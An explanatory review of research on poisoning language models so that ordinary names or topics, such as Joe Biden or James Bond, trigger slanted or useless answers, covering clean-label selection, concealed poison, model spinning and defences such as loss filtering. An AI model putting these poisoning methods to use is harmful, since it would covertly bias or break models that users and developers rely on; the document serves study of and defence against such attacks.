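# Ordinary names and topics as triggers in poisoned language models

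## How an ordinary name or topic can act as a trigger

A chatbot can answer almost every question normally but often respond negatively when one particular politician comes up. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, with Joe Biden as the politician. They replaced 52 of the roughly 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, a small open model, to answer requests. The share of negative answers to test questions about Biden rose from 0 to 40 per cent, and a user would not have to type anything unusual to get one.

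Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The trigger is the input feature that switches on the planted behaviour, and the payload is that behaviour. A trigger can be a person whom users mention in ordinary use, which makes it an entity trigger. Products, companies and topics of debate can also serve as triggers.

### How an outsider's examples get in

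Developers first pretrain a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue documents fluently but not to follow requests well. They then train it further on pairs of instructions and answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Each pair adjusts the model's weights to make the answer more probable given the instruction. Instruction tuning is meant to teach behaviour that carries over to tasks the model has never seen, and attackers exploit this. If a few dozen pairs have little in common except a name in the instruction and a slant in the answer, the model tends to associate the name with the slant, while thousands of clean pairs keep the rest of its behaviour as it was.

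Few developers write all those pairs themselves. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note that Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open datasets, and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that users had submitted through its online interface. An attacker can submit data like anyone else. Yan and colleagues add that an attacker could also publish and promote a dataset that a developer then adopts, or work as a supplier of annotated data. In these scenarios, the attacker supplies data but doesn't see the model's weights or control the training run.

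Outsiders have manipulated deployed systems in this way before, though simpler ones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users. It also mentions an extremist group that tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. The second attack relied on a phrase that an innocent person might type.

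The attacker can also be the model's developer. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assume that someone with an ideological aim fine-tunes a model and publishes it on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where others adopt it knowing little about its training data. Such a developer could add an instruction to every prompt instead of training the behavior into the weights, but Yan and colleagues point out that users could then coax the model into revealing the instruction and reviewers could find it in the logs.

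Poisoned examples can be clean-label or dirty-label. In a clean-label example the answer is correct for its input, as when a favourable text that mentions the target is labelled "favourable". In a dirty-label example the answer is wrong. Using only clean labels limits the attacker's choice of examples, but Wan and colleagues explain that these examples slip past annotators who check them by hand, and that they keep working even if the developer discards the labels and supplies its own. Both terms come from classification, where a label is right or wrong. They fit long free-text answers less well, because an essay that dwells on a politician's failures can be slanted without containing a false sentence.

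Experimenters usually report the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. For example, 52 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000 give a rate of 0.1 per cent. Counts of the same order of magnitude can give quite different rates. Wan and colleagues needed about a hundred clean-label examples, but their training set for that experiment held only some 5,000, so the rate was near 2 per cent.

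The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. When the trigger is a named entity, this rate should be compared with a baseline, because a model's answers about a real name already have some slant before poisoning. Yan and colleagues found that unpoisoned Alpaca spoke positively about Biden in 82.5 per cent of its answers. Poisoning it to be more positive raised the figure to 93 per cent, an increase of only 10.5 percentage points.

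### Names against inserted strings

Much of the earlier work used triggers that no user would produce by accident, such as a small pattern of pixels on an image or a rare string of characters in a sentence. The attacker trains the model to react to the trigger and later has to get it into an input. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) distinguish these from semantic backdoors, which the content of an unmodified input can set off. For example, their film-review classifier called a review positive if it mentioned one chosen director. The trigger should appear in only a small share of the inputs that people really supply. The planted task and the proper task require different answers on inputs that contain it, so if the trigger were common, the model would visibly fail at its job.

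With an entity trigger, the attacker has nothing more to do after training. Innocent users set off the payload, and there may be a great many of them. Yan and colleagues stress the contrast with jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, which both need somebody to act at the moment of use. In a jailbreak, a malicious user manipulates the model, and in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

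Searching for odd tokens also fails to find these triggers. ONION, a defence from 2021, finds out-of-place words using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. A random string is easy to spot this way, but "Joe Biden" is highly predictable in a question about health policy. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about public figures and ideologies in general. Such cues are common in harmless data, so defenders cannot find them by looking for rare words. Tools that search the model for its trigger have a related problem. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that forces one particular output when added to any input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that such a search can, by construction, detect only universal patterns, and a director's name in a film review is not one.

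Topic triggers are looser than token triggers but do not seem to work less well. Das and colleagues compared the two in over a thousand evaluations and found that both could induce the target behaviour. Topic triggers were generally better at planting negative bias, and both kinds struggled to plant positive bias. The study assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process and can poison any amount of the data, so its results are weaker evidence about an outsider with a few dozen poisoned examples.

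A fixed string is either in a prompt or not, but it can be unclear whether a prompt falls under a trigger like "discussing Joe Biden". Whether a question about "the 46th president", or about his party, activates the trigger depends on what the model learned from the poisoned examples, which the attacker can only partly predict. Researchers therefore test the trigger's boundary with two kinds of prompt. Held-out phrasings refer to the entity in ways the poisoned examples never used, while contrast prompts resemble the triggering ones but concern something else. If the payload appears on contrast prompts, the effect has leaked beyond the intended trigger. Researchers also use held-out tasks, which are kinds of task absent from training, to test whether the effect extends beyond the tasks in which the attacker planted it.

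An entity trigger exposes the attack to ordinary users. A secret string can go untyped indefinitely in a deployed model, but a slant on a politician is visible to everyone who asks about him, including journalists and his own staff. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, suggest that people may take a while to notice anomalous outputs where a model produces text in high volume. Yan and colleagues read their own model's answers and judged the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources. Neither remark rests on a study of real users, so it is hard to say how quickly someone would notice the bias or how much risk the attacker runs.

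### A slant on the entity, or a fault that the entity sets off

In the Biden example, the payload makes the model speak badly of the person whose name triggers it. A name can also trigger behaviour unrelated to the person or thing named. Wan and colleagues trained models that failed to translate, summarise or classify a text properly if it contained a chosen name, and that often returned a single character. The director's name in the film-review classifier also worked this way, since it changed the verdict on other people's films. A topic can also be a trigger. Yan and colleagues used requests for Python code as the trigger, and the payload was a fixed, harmless line that the model inserted into its programs.

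A tester can easily show that a name causes a translation to fail. If the model translates correctly after the tester swaps in another name, there is no obvious innocent explanation. The same swap is much weaker evidence that a name triggers slanted answers, because two politicians with different records should get different answers, and the tester has no reference text to show how much they should differ.

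Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trace this to the number of acceptable outputs. A negative review has only one correct sentiment label, so a classifier that gives it the attacker's label is wrong. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can choose a flattering one every time without making an error that a standard metric would detect. Their "spinned" summarisation models largely kept their scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, while the sentiment of their summaries shifted in the direction the attacker chose.

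The difficulty shows up again when one tries to define the effect. Min and colleagues measure how far a concept shifts a model's answers as

Δ = P(answer in A | concept present) − P(answer in A | concept absent),

where A is a set of answers that share a stance. The cause of the shift appears nowhere in the expression. A model that absorbed hostile news coverage of a politician can have the same Δ as a model that somebody poisoned.

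Ordinary models show such shifts. Min and colleagues audited five of them, including GPT-4o, on twelve sensitive topics, with 360 prompts per model and six sampled answers per prompt. Their method flags a model when its six answers to a prompt all agree in substance and most of the other models disagree. It flagged models on nine of the twelve topics. Mistral-7B, for instance, was uniformly favourable about Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, while the other models raised concerns about transparency. Min and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

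Min and colleagues also planted a hostile stance towards a well-known figure, "Entity-X", in four small models. The training set contained 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about the person and 100 neutral controls. The audit flagged between 71 and 100 per cent of the prompts about Entity-X in the poisoned models, with average suspicion scores of 86.5 to 91.7 out of 100 for the flagged prompts. But it also flagged the untouched Llama-3.1 for negative framing of Entity-X on one prompt, with a score of 85. The poisoned models stood out because they showed the slant more often, and a more restrained attacker could presumably narrow that gap. Min and colleagues say that settling whether somebody planted a slant would require independent evidence, such as records of the training data and any fine-tuning, or an examination of the model's internal mechanism.

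### Backdoor or targeted poisoning

Researchers disagree, with some reason, about what to call these attacks. Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning into three categories. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall. Targeted poisoning causes errors on specific clean test inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to make errors on any test input that contains a trigger, a specific pattern the attacker put into the poisoned samples. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning, because its trigger is part of the core meaning of the user's request rather than a pattern someone adds. They still use "backdoor" loosely, since a condition still makes the model misbehave.

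"Semantic backdoor" is probably the least misleading name for an attack triggered by an ordinary name or topic, though it fits imperfectly because the attacker leaves the input untouched. Cinà and colleagues observe that attacks aimed at particular test instances are not expected to carry over to other inputs, even of the same class. But an attacker who picks a politician wants the attack to work on every question about that politician, in any wording. Their survey's notation also lists a "semantical trigger" among the attack strategies, so it does not limit triggers to stamped patterns.

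A task can also be the trigger, with an entity as the planted output. *PoisonForge*, a May 2026 benchmark by Sun, Suri and colleagues, mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of 12 models then included the attacker's chosen entity, such as a country or a year, in more than 70 per cent of the poems they wrote. On unrelated tasks, the entity appeared in under 0.5 per cent of outputs on average.

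## The first experiments, with a phone, a film and politicians

Researchers began turning ordinary names into triggers for text models in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. They used small models. The film-review classifier from *Blind Backdoors* had 82 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), while even small chatbots now have billions. Most of the early models also did a single job, such as marking a review as positive or negative, so the experiments can show how reliably a name sets off a payload but little about whether the effect spreads to other tasks.

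### A director's name in film reviews

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built their classifier from RoBERTa, a text model that other researchers had pretrained. They trained it further on 10,000 reviews from the film website IMDb, each labelled positive or negative, and kept 5,000 for testing. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time, and the payload was a positive label.

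The attacker in this experiment slips malicious code into the software that a developer uses for training, in the part that calculates how far the model's answers are from the right ones. During training, that code copies ordinary reviews, overwrites a random part of each copy with "Ed Wood", labels the copies positive and trains the model on them along with the genuine reviews. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. This is not strictly data poisoning, because the attacker adds nothing to the training set, but the model still learns from dirty-label examples much like those a data poisoner would supply.

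The share of reviews mentioning Ed Wood that the classifier marked as positive rose from 53 to 98 per cent, while its accuracy on the ordinary test reviews fell only from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent. Few of those test reviews mentioned Ed Wood, so the 98 per cent presumably comes mostly from reviews to which the experimenters had added his name. The experimenters also print two unedited reviews that the clean model marked as negative and the altered one as positive. In one, the writer calls the film awful in every respect and mentions Ed Wood only to say that even he could have done better.

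Those two reviews illustrate what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mean by a backdoor that needs no modification at inference time, when the trained model is used on new input. The attacker inserts the name into reviews during training but has no access to later reviews, and doesn't need it, because some of them will mention Ed Wood anyway. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that similar backdoors could work in toxic comment filters and résumé screening software.

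The experiment tested only one task and the director's exact name. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed steady, and since film reviews mention many other directors, this is rough evidence that their names didn't trigger the attack. It doesn't show whether "Wood" alone would have changed the verdict.

### A film title and a telephone

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) assumed a much weaker attacker in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. This attacker can only add a few examples to the training set and doesn't know the weights of the model that the developer will train, but does need some knowledge of the dataset and the type of model. Attackers had already done something similar but cruder to Gmail's spam filter.

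Their classifier was another version of RoBERTa, trained on 67,439 labelled sentences and sentence fragments from film reviews. The payload was again a positive label. The three triggers were the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", the conference name "Empirical Methods in NLP", and "this talentless actor", an insult that one would expect to be hard to turn into a sign of praise. Wallace and colleagues tested each trigger on 100 negative sentences that the model had not trained on. They replaced the main noun phrase in each sentence with the trigger, so that "This movie is boring" became "James Bond: No Time to Die is boring". The attack success rate was the share of these 100 sentences that the model labelled positive.

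In the simpler version of the attack, the poisoned examples were negative sentences that contained the trigger phrase and were labelled "positive". Fifty of them, a poisoning rate of about 0.07 per cent, gave a success rate of 100 per cent for all three phrases. Accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points from 94.8 per cent. The abstract refers to inputs containing "James Bond", but the test sentences used the film's full title and included no held-out phrasings such as "the new Bond film".

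These examples are easy to find, because their labels are plainly wrong and a developer who noticed strange verdicts on one film could search the training set for its title. Wallace and colleagues therefore made a second version in which the poisoned examples never contain the title. They started with sentences that contained it and used an automated search to replace words until no part of the title was left. The search chose replacements that still pushed a model trained on the result towards the payload. This can work because every training example changes weights that the model also uses for other sentences, so a sentence without the title can still shift the verdict on sentences with it.

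Similarity between the altered sentences and sentences about the film does not fully explain why the poisoning works. Wallace and colleagues compared the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts each sentence. Before poisoning, many of the altered examples were farther from the test sentences about the film than ordinary training examples were.

Hiding the phrase made the attack about half as effective. With 50 concealed examples, the success rate for the Bond title was 49 per cent, and results varied between triggers. A company using such a model to measure opinion would still count about half of the complaints containing the phrase as praise. Concealment also left many of the sentences in broken English, and their labels were no more accurate than before. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* discusses a much later attack that also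 leaves the name out of the poisoned text.

Wallace and colleagues then tried a model that writes text. They took a small language model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on about 50,000 Reddit comments so that it would write the next comment in a thread. They wanted the trigger "Apple iPhone" to make the model write a negative continuation. In the simpler version, the poisoned texts were harsh statements about the phone, which someone reading them one at a time would probably take for ordinary complaints. They prompted the model with "Apple iPhone", generated 100 continuations and judged by hand how many were negative.

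Poisoning changed generated text less easily than it changed a classifier's verdict. Even when the poisoned examples contained the phrase, the language model began to write negative sentences only once there were at least 50 of them, a number that had already brought the classifier to 100 per cent. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20 per cent of the continuations were negative, though a sample of 100 makes that figure uncertain by several points either way. The gap between the two models is not very surprising. A classifier chooses once between two labels, so a small change can be enough to flip its answer, whereas a continuation has many words and the model has plausible neutral options at each one.

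Wallace and colleagues also looked for ways to stop the attack on the classifier. Ending training early helped somewhat, because accuracy rose quickly and levelled off while the attack's success grew slowly. But a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success and so can't tell when to stop.

They also tried ranking the training data so that a reader would find the poisoned examples sooner. Without the fragments, the poisoned training set had 6,970 examples. They first ranked these by perplexity, with the strangest sentences at the top. The top 622, about 9 per cent, contained only 18 of the 50 concealed examples, partly because genuine film reviews are often contorted too. Ranking examples by how close their internal representations were to those of the misclassified test sentences worked better, but a reader would still have to go through 1,555 examples, more than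 a fifth of the total, to find 42 of the 50. This method also requires the developer to already know the trigger phrase, which is hard when any name might be one.

In 2023 Wan and colleagues reused the Bond trigger to ask whether poison planted in some tasks would carry over to others.

### Summaries with a chosen tone

The film-review classifiers had to give wrong answers to satisfy the attacker. In July 2021 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced model spinning, an attack on summarisation models that mostly avoids this, in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*. They extended it in *Spinning Language Models*. Their recurring example is a model that writes positive summaries of any article that mentions a certain politician. They deliberately kept controversial names out of the experiments, however, and tested triggers such as "Bolshevik", "Prime Minister", "United Nations"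 and "Twitter".

In an ordinary backdoor the attacker knows in advance which output the trigger should produce. That doesn't work for summaries, since each article needs its own. A meta-backdoor instead specifies a condition that the output must meet. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write it as a function

t*: Y → {0, 1},

where Y is the set of possible outputs and the function returns 1 if an output does what the attacker wants. For the film-review classifier the check would be trivial, because one only has to see whether the label is "positive". For a summary it takes another model, a sentiment classifier that reads the summary and judges its tone.

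Task and payload are compatible whenever at least one acceptable summary of an article also meets the condition. Spinning should therefore fail on articles so bleak that no coherent summary of them is positive, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the model often kept to a negative summary of such articles.

The attacker here controls the training itself, a much stronger assumption than Wallace and colleagues made. In the July paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that to poison the data instead, an attacker would have to write positive summaries of many different articles by hand, because a program that writes them is what the attacker is trying to build. (Chatbots will now write such text on request, so this obstacle has largely gone.) The researchers instead attached a sentiment classifier to the summariser's output during training and gave the summariser several goals at once.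 It had to summarise ordinary articles well without making the summaries more positive. For copies of the articles with the trigger inserted, it had to produce positive summaries that stayed close to the human-written ones. A company that trains models for others could do this.

The main experiments used BART, a summarisation model with 140 million parameters, and about 204,000 BBC articles, each with a short summary. The table gives the share of summaries that the sentiment classifier judged positive, along with ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts shared single words. The trigger figures come from articles into which the experimenters inserted the trigger.

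| Trigger | Positive summaries (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean model | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Mozilla | 70.7 | 39.3 |
| Twitter | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Mark De Man (an invented name) | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Prime Minister | 51.9 | 40.9 |
| United Nations | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| David Attenborough | 49.6 | 41.0 |

All of these triggers worked, including a name that belongs to nobody, but the office and the international organisation gained only about ten points, compared with 28 for Twitter. How common a name is doesn't explain the difference, since "Mozilla" was rare in the articles. The triggers that changed the tone most also lowered ROUGE the most, so a conflict between task and payload is harder to avoid in practice than in principle. Part of the loss comes from the test itself, since in the July paper putting a trigger word into the articles lowered even the clean model's ROUGE-1, from 41.6 to 41.0.

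The sentiment figures also don't show that the model praised the named person or organisation, because the condition applies to the tone of the whole summary. One sample article was about a lion that escaped from a South African park. With the trigger inserted, the model's summary called the lion "badass" and did not mention the trigger.

Some outputs would make the attack easy to notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the summariser sometimes produced a string of positive words unrelated to the article. They also spun GPT-2, an early text generator. The share of positive continuations for prompts with the trigger rose from 48 to 94 per cent, but the sample texts use the word "fantastic" over and over. On prompts without the trigger the share fell to 35 per cent, probably because the training goal that kept ordinary text from becoming more positive pushed it too far the other way.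 The effect on summaries also varied by dataset, with a gain of 23.5 points on chat conversations and only 2.5 on a large collection of newspaper articles.

In their later paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested an attack through data alone. They had a spun summariser write summaries of articles containing the trigger, kept those that were both accurate and positive, and added them to the clean training set. A model that a victim trained on this mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7 per cent of articles with the trigger. The gain was about half of what direct control of training had produced. The attacker supplied 79,960 examples, roughly 28 per cent of the enlarged dataset and far more than the 50 that Wallace and colleagues used. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report only this amount, so the result can't show how few examples would have been enough.

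Further training on clean data also weakened the spin. After 50,000 more steps, the sentiment score for articles with the trigger had fallen to 0.45, against 0.41 for a clean model, and the July paper presents this as a remedy. The later paper reports a similar test with almost the same result, 44.8 per cent positive against 41.2, but presents it as evidence that some spin survives a victim's own training. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer who trained such a model further would remove most of the effect, but not all of it, without knowing it was there.

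To find a spun model, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed inserting each name from a list of candidates into many test articles and measuring how much the summaries change. If one name changes them far more than the others, the model is suspect. The tester needs no access to the weights and doesn't have to guess the payload, but the trigger has to be on the list, and each added name means running the whole test set again. They tried this on models with "Twitter" as the trigger, using a list of 40 company names, and the test picked out "Twitter". "Facebook" also scored high, though it had not been a trigger in training, which they attributed to the two words' similar meanings.

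## "James Bond" and unseen tasks: poisoning Tk-Instruct

Wan and colleagues tested whether the effect of a poisoned name carries over to new tasks, as a skill does. They put poisoned examples into some of a model's training tasks and counted its errors on tasks absent from training. They say they were the first to show this kind of spread in large language models.

They used Tk-Instruct, which other researchers had made by instruction-tuning Google's T5 language model, and trained versions with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of more than 1,600 language tasks that is open to outside contributions. Every prompt contained a definition of the task and two worked examples before the text itself. The attacker did not tamper with the worked examples, so even a poisoned model had two correct demonstrations in its prompt.

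Wan and colleagues ran two main experiments, and their printed examples from both use "James Bond" as a stand-in for any name. In one, the payload was a favourable verdict in any classification task, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment under moderation. They call this positive polarity. A moderation filter poisoned this way would pass abuse that mentions Bond. In the other, the payload was a useless answer to any kind of request.

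### Correct labels that still shift the model

The obvious way to make a model favour Bond with correct labels is to add texts that praise him. Wan and colleagues argue that most such texts would have little effect, and they explain why with a much simpler classifier than Tk-Instruct. It ignores word order and counts how often each n-gram (a word or a short run of words) occurs in a text. Each n-gram has a weight, and the text's total score is

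s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the number of times that n-gram i occurs and wᵢ is its weight. The classifier converts the score into a probability that the text is positive,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

so a score of 0 means even odds and a large positive score means near certainty.

Training then compares this probability with the label. For a text labelled positive, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is L = −ln p. Its gradient with respect to w_T, the weight of the trigger phrase, is

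∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^s),

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs. The factor 1 / (1 + e^s) equals 1 − p, the amount by which the classifier's probability falls short of the label. The factor x_T appears because every mention adds w_T to the score once more. A training step moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises w_T, and the name then counts in favour of any later text that contains it.

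A glowing review that mentions Bond once might have a score of 3. The classifier already gives it a 95 per cent chance of being positive, and the gradient is −1 / (1 + e³), or about −0.05. Another text labelled positive might mention Bond three times and have a score of −2. The classifier gives it only a 12 per cent chance, and the gradient is −3 / (1 + e⁻²), or about −2.6, so this one text moves the weight as far as more than fifty of the glowing reviews would. The lower score accounts for a factor of nearly 19 and the extra mentions for a factor of 3.

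In the glowing review, the other words already account for the label, so training changes the weights very little. In the second text, the other words suggest the wrong label, so training has to raise the weights of all the words to reach the right one. The name occurs three times, so its weight increases three times as much as that of a word that occurs once. Texts that are only just positive and keep repeating the name therefore move the model most, even though their labels are all correct.

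The formula also explains why wrong labels make a stronger attack. The factor 1 − p can't exceed 1, and a scathing review labelled "positive" comes close to that limit. An attacker who uses only correct labels has to find positive texts that score low, which are scarce and tend to be lukewarm.

Tk-Instruct is not a linear classifier, so Wan and colleagues used the formula only as a guide to choosing texts. They gave each candidate text x the score

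φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x)),

where count(x) is the number of mentions of the trigger and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across all candidates. The probability came from a separate instruction-tuned model that stood in for the victim's, because the attacker cannot see the victim's weights.

Searching for texts that are labeled positive but that a model rates as negative turns up many mislabeled texts. Wan and colleagues removed these by hand to keep the attack clean-label, and the remaining texts were often, in their words, "marginally positive". One of their printed examples is little more than a greeting to Bond. An annotator has no reason to object to its "positive" label, and the claim that such poison slips past manual checks is based on this. However, Wan and colleagues did not test this on annotators, and a reader who saw a hundred such texts together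 might well wonder why Bond appeared so often.

Single-task classifiers provide independent evidence for the part of the argument about low scores. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) inserted triggers into correctly labelled texts, choosing either random texts or those to which a separate classifier had given the lowest probability of the correct label. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger type, the average attack success rate was 0.422 with random texts and 0.677 with the low-probability ones.

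That average probably overstates the gain. In six of the 48 random-choice runs, the attack success rate was zero and the accuracy looked like that of a classifier that gives every text the same label, so training had probably failed. Without those six combinations, the averages are about 0.48 and 0.68, still a clear difference. The triggers were inserted sentences, rare strings, a Biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. None was a name that users would mention anyway, so the experiment supports the account of how a model learns an association but provides little evidence about entity triggers in particular.

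### Thirteen tasks absent from training

For the polarity experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were about sentiment, such as film reviews, and half about toxic comments. They poisoned five of the ten, three on sentiment and two on toxicity, and spread the poisoned examples evenly among them. Then they tested the model on thirteen held-out tasks. In four, it had to judge the sentiment of tweets or of product and food reviews, and in nine it had to decide whether a text contained hate speech, threats, obscenity or something similar.

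In each held-out task, the researchers inserted "James Bond" into texts with a negative label and counted how many the model labelled positive. With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8 per cent of these texts, while its accuracy on ordinary test data did not change. In one of the printed errors, the model found no threat in a message to Bond whose writer hopes that somebody in jail will stab him.

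The clean-label attack was weaker but still worked. The model misclassified 55.6 per cent of the negative texts with 100 poisoned examples, 71.6 per cent with 200, and 77.6 per cent with 400. Even 400 clean-label examples were less effective than 100 wrongly labelled ones. Those 400 examples made up about 8 per cent of a training set of some 5,000, a share that an outsider would rarely supply to a dataset of realistic size.

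Besides "James Bond", Wan and colleagues tried the trigger phrases from the 2020 experiments of Wallace and colleagues, and each worked to a substantial degree, even the insult "this talentless actor". They also reversed the payload so that "James Bond" would make a verdict negative, and the misclassification rate was 81 per cent. A hundred poisoned examples were thus enough to override what the model had learned about a phrase during pretraining.

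How far the effect spread depends on how different the held-out tasks were from the training tasks. None of the thirteen datasets was used in training, but two of them test for toxicity and for insults, as the two poisoned toxicity datasets did, and the sentiment tasks use the same question as in training, applied to tweets and groceries instead of films. The spread to threats and obscenity is more informative. The answers also differ in wording from task to task, which means the model had learned something broader than a link between the name and the word "positive".

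This broader link seems to depend on how the dirty-label examples are chosen. Randomly chosen texts gave a misclassification rate of 83.8 per cent on the held-out sentiment tasks but only 37.7 per cent on the toxicity tasks. Texts chosen with the scoring rule gave 69.2 and 70.7 per cent. The rule therefore did worse on sentiment but much better on toxicity, where the datasets vary more. Both of its figures are well below the 92.8 per cent of the main result, so this comparison probably used a different model or a run in which the attack worked less well. Results did vary between runs, and one 11-billion-parameter model with 200 poisoned examples was less affected than the trend would predict. When Wan and colleagues averaged three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, more poisoned examples almost always led to more errors.

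Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that a backdoor spread similarly from one kind of review to others. They used FLAN-T5, another instruction-tuned descendant of T5, mostly in a small version with 80 million parameters. The trigger was the phrase "tell me seriously", and the only training data were sentences about films. They inserted the phrase into 181 positive sentences, 5 per cent of the positive ones, and left the labels unchanged. The model then labelled 99 per cent of negative film sentences positive when they contained the phrase. On datasets it had not trained on, the figure was 73 per cent for longer film reviews, 85 per cent for Yelp reviews of businesses and 77 per cent for Amazon product reviews. A model trained on the same sentences without poison made this error on fewer than 10 per cent of the texts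 in each dataset.

All four of those datasets are built around the same question, so the result shows transfer between subjects rather than between tasks. In the same study, Raghuram and colleagues poisoned only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the negative class for their dirty-label attacks, at most a tenth of the share they usually needed with clean (correct) labels.

### Useless answers to any request

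Classification gives the attacker an easy target because every task has a favourable label. In their other experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared. They trained it on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. The collection groups tasks into categories such as title generation, and whole categories were left out of training, so the test tasks were further from the training data than the thirteen above.

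The poisoned examples were ordinary inputs with the name added and a wrong answer attached. The wrong answer was a random word in one version and the name itself in the other. The second version lowered scores on the tasks' usual accuracy measures by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for the first.

The poisoned model had seen examples in which the right response to a text about Bond was "James Bond", but on new tasks it often produced a single character or ended its answer at once. Its answers to inputs containing the name averaged 2 characters, against 27 for an unpoisoned model. Wan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The fault that appears in use need not resemble anything in the poisoned examples, so a defender who searches the training data for it could find nothing.

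Unlike the polarity attack, this one used only wrong answers, and an annotator reading the examples would see that most make no sense. Wan and colleagues consider such an attack relevant where a developer collects user data automatically and nobody reads it. Their claim about correctly labelled poison applies only to the polarity experiment.

The number of tasks the attacker could poison made the largest difference. Wan and colleagues always used 756 poisoned examples but varied the number of tasks containing them. With all the examples in two tasks, the poisoned model lost 10.6 points on the held-out tasks when the name appeared. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1, because inserting a name into a text makes some reference answers wrong, so the attack had almost no effect. With 18 tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs. With 36 tasks, it was between 42.9 and 46.0 in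 every run.

A likely reason is that every prompt includes a definition of its task. If only two tasks are poisoned, the model can fit the poison by learning to respond to "James Bond" in those tasks alone. When 36 different definitions are paired with the same strange answer, the name is the simplest thing they share. Wan and colleagues say only that more tasks should help the effect generalise, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the numbers.

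An outsider who contributes one dataset is therefore less of a threat than someone whose examples appear in dozens. But the number of examples in each task hardly mattered. With only five poisoned examples per task, the average loss was still 38.8 points. Limiting how much each contributor may add to one task would therefore help little unless developers also limited the number of tasks.

On inputs without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.24, so a standard benchmark would give no warning.

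### Opposite results for larger models

Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the polarity experiment with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. The 11-billion-parameter model misclassified no more than the 3-billion one, whose rate was already close to 100 per cent. The pattern was the same in the clean-label attack, where the smallest model misclassified only 24.8 per cent of texts. Larger models also reached a given misclassification rate after fewer passes through the training data.

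In the any-task experiment, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. Wan and colleagues' claim in the abstract that larger models are increasingly vulnerable is therefore true of only one of the two attacks. They also report there useless outputs on "hundreds of held-out tasks", although the experiment had 119.

For the polarity result, they suggest that large models learn new things from fewer examples and transfer them between tasks more effectively, which helps with honest data but also helps an attacker. They give no reason for the reverse trend. Perhaps larger models follow written instructions better and are therefore harder to train to ignore them. A model can treat Bond as good and still classify a review as asked, whereas a one-character reply conflicts with almost every request. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The evidence for both trends comes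 from a few sizes of a single model family, and Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size in twelve newer models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

### Filtering by loss and stopping early

The gradient formula helps defenders because the texts with the most effect on the name's weight usually have a high loss. A text labelled positive has a loss of −ln p, which is about 0.05 for the glowing review with a score of 3 and about 2.1 for the text with a score of −2. An attacker who used only glowing reviews would avoid a filter based on loss but would also barely affect the model.

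Wan and colleagues turned this into a defence. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs (passes through the training data) on the polarity data with 100 dirty-label examples. They computed its loss on every training example and removed those with the highest loss. This cut 6.3 per cent of the data, or some 300 of about 5,000 examples, including 50 of the 100 poisoned ones. They then trained a new model on the remaining data, which still contained 50 poisoned examples, and it misclassified 35.2 per cent of the texts containing the name.

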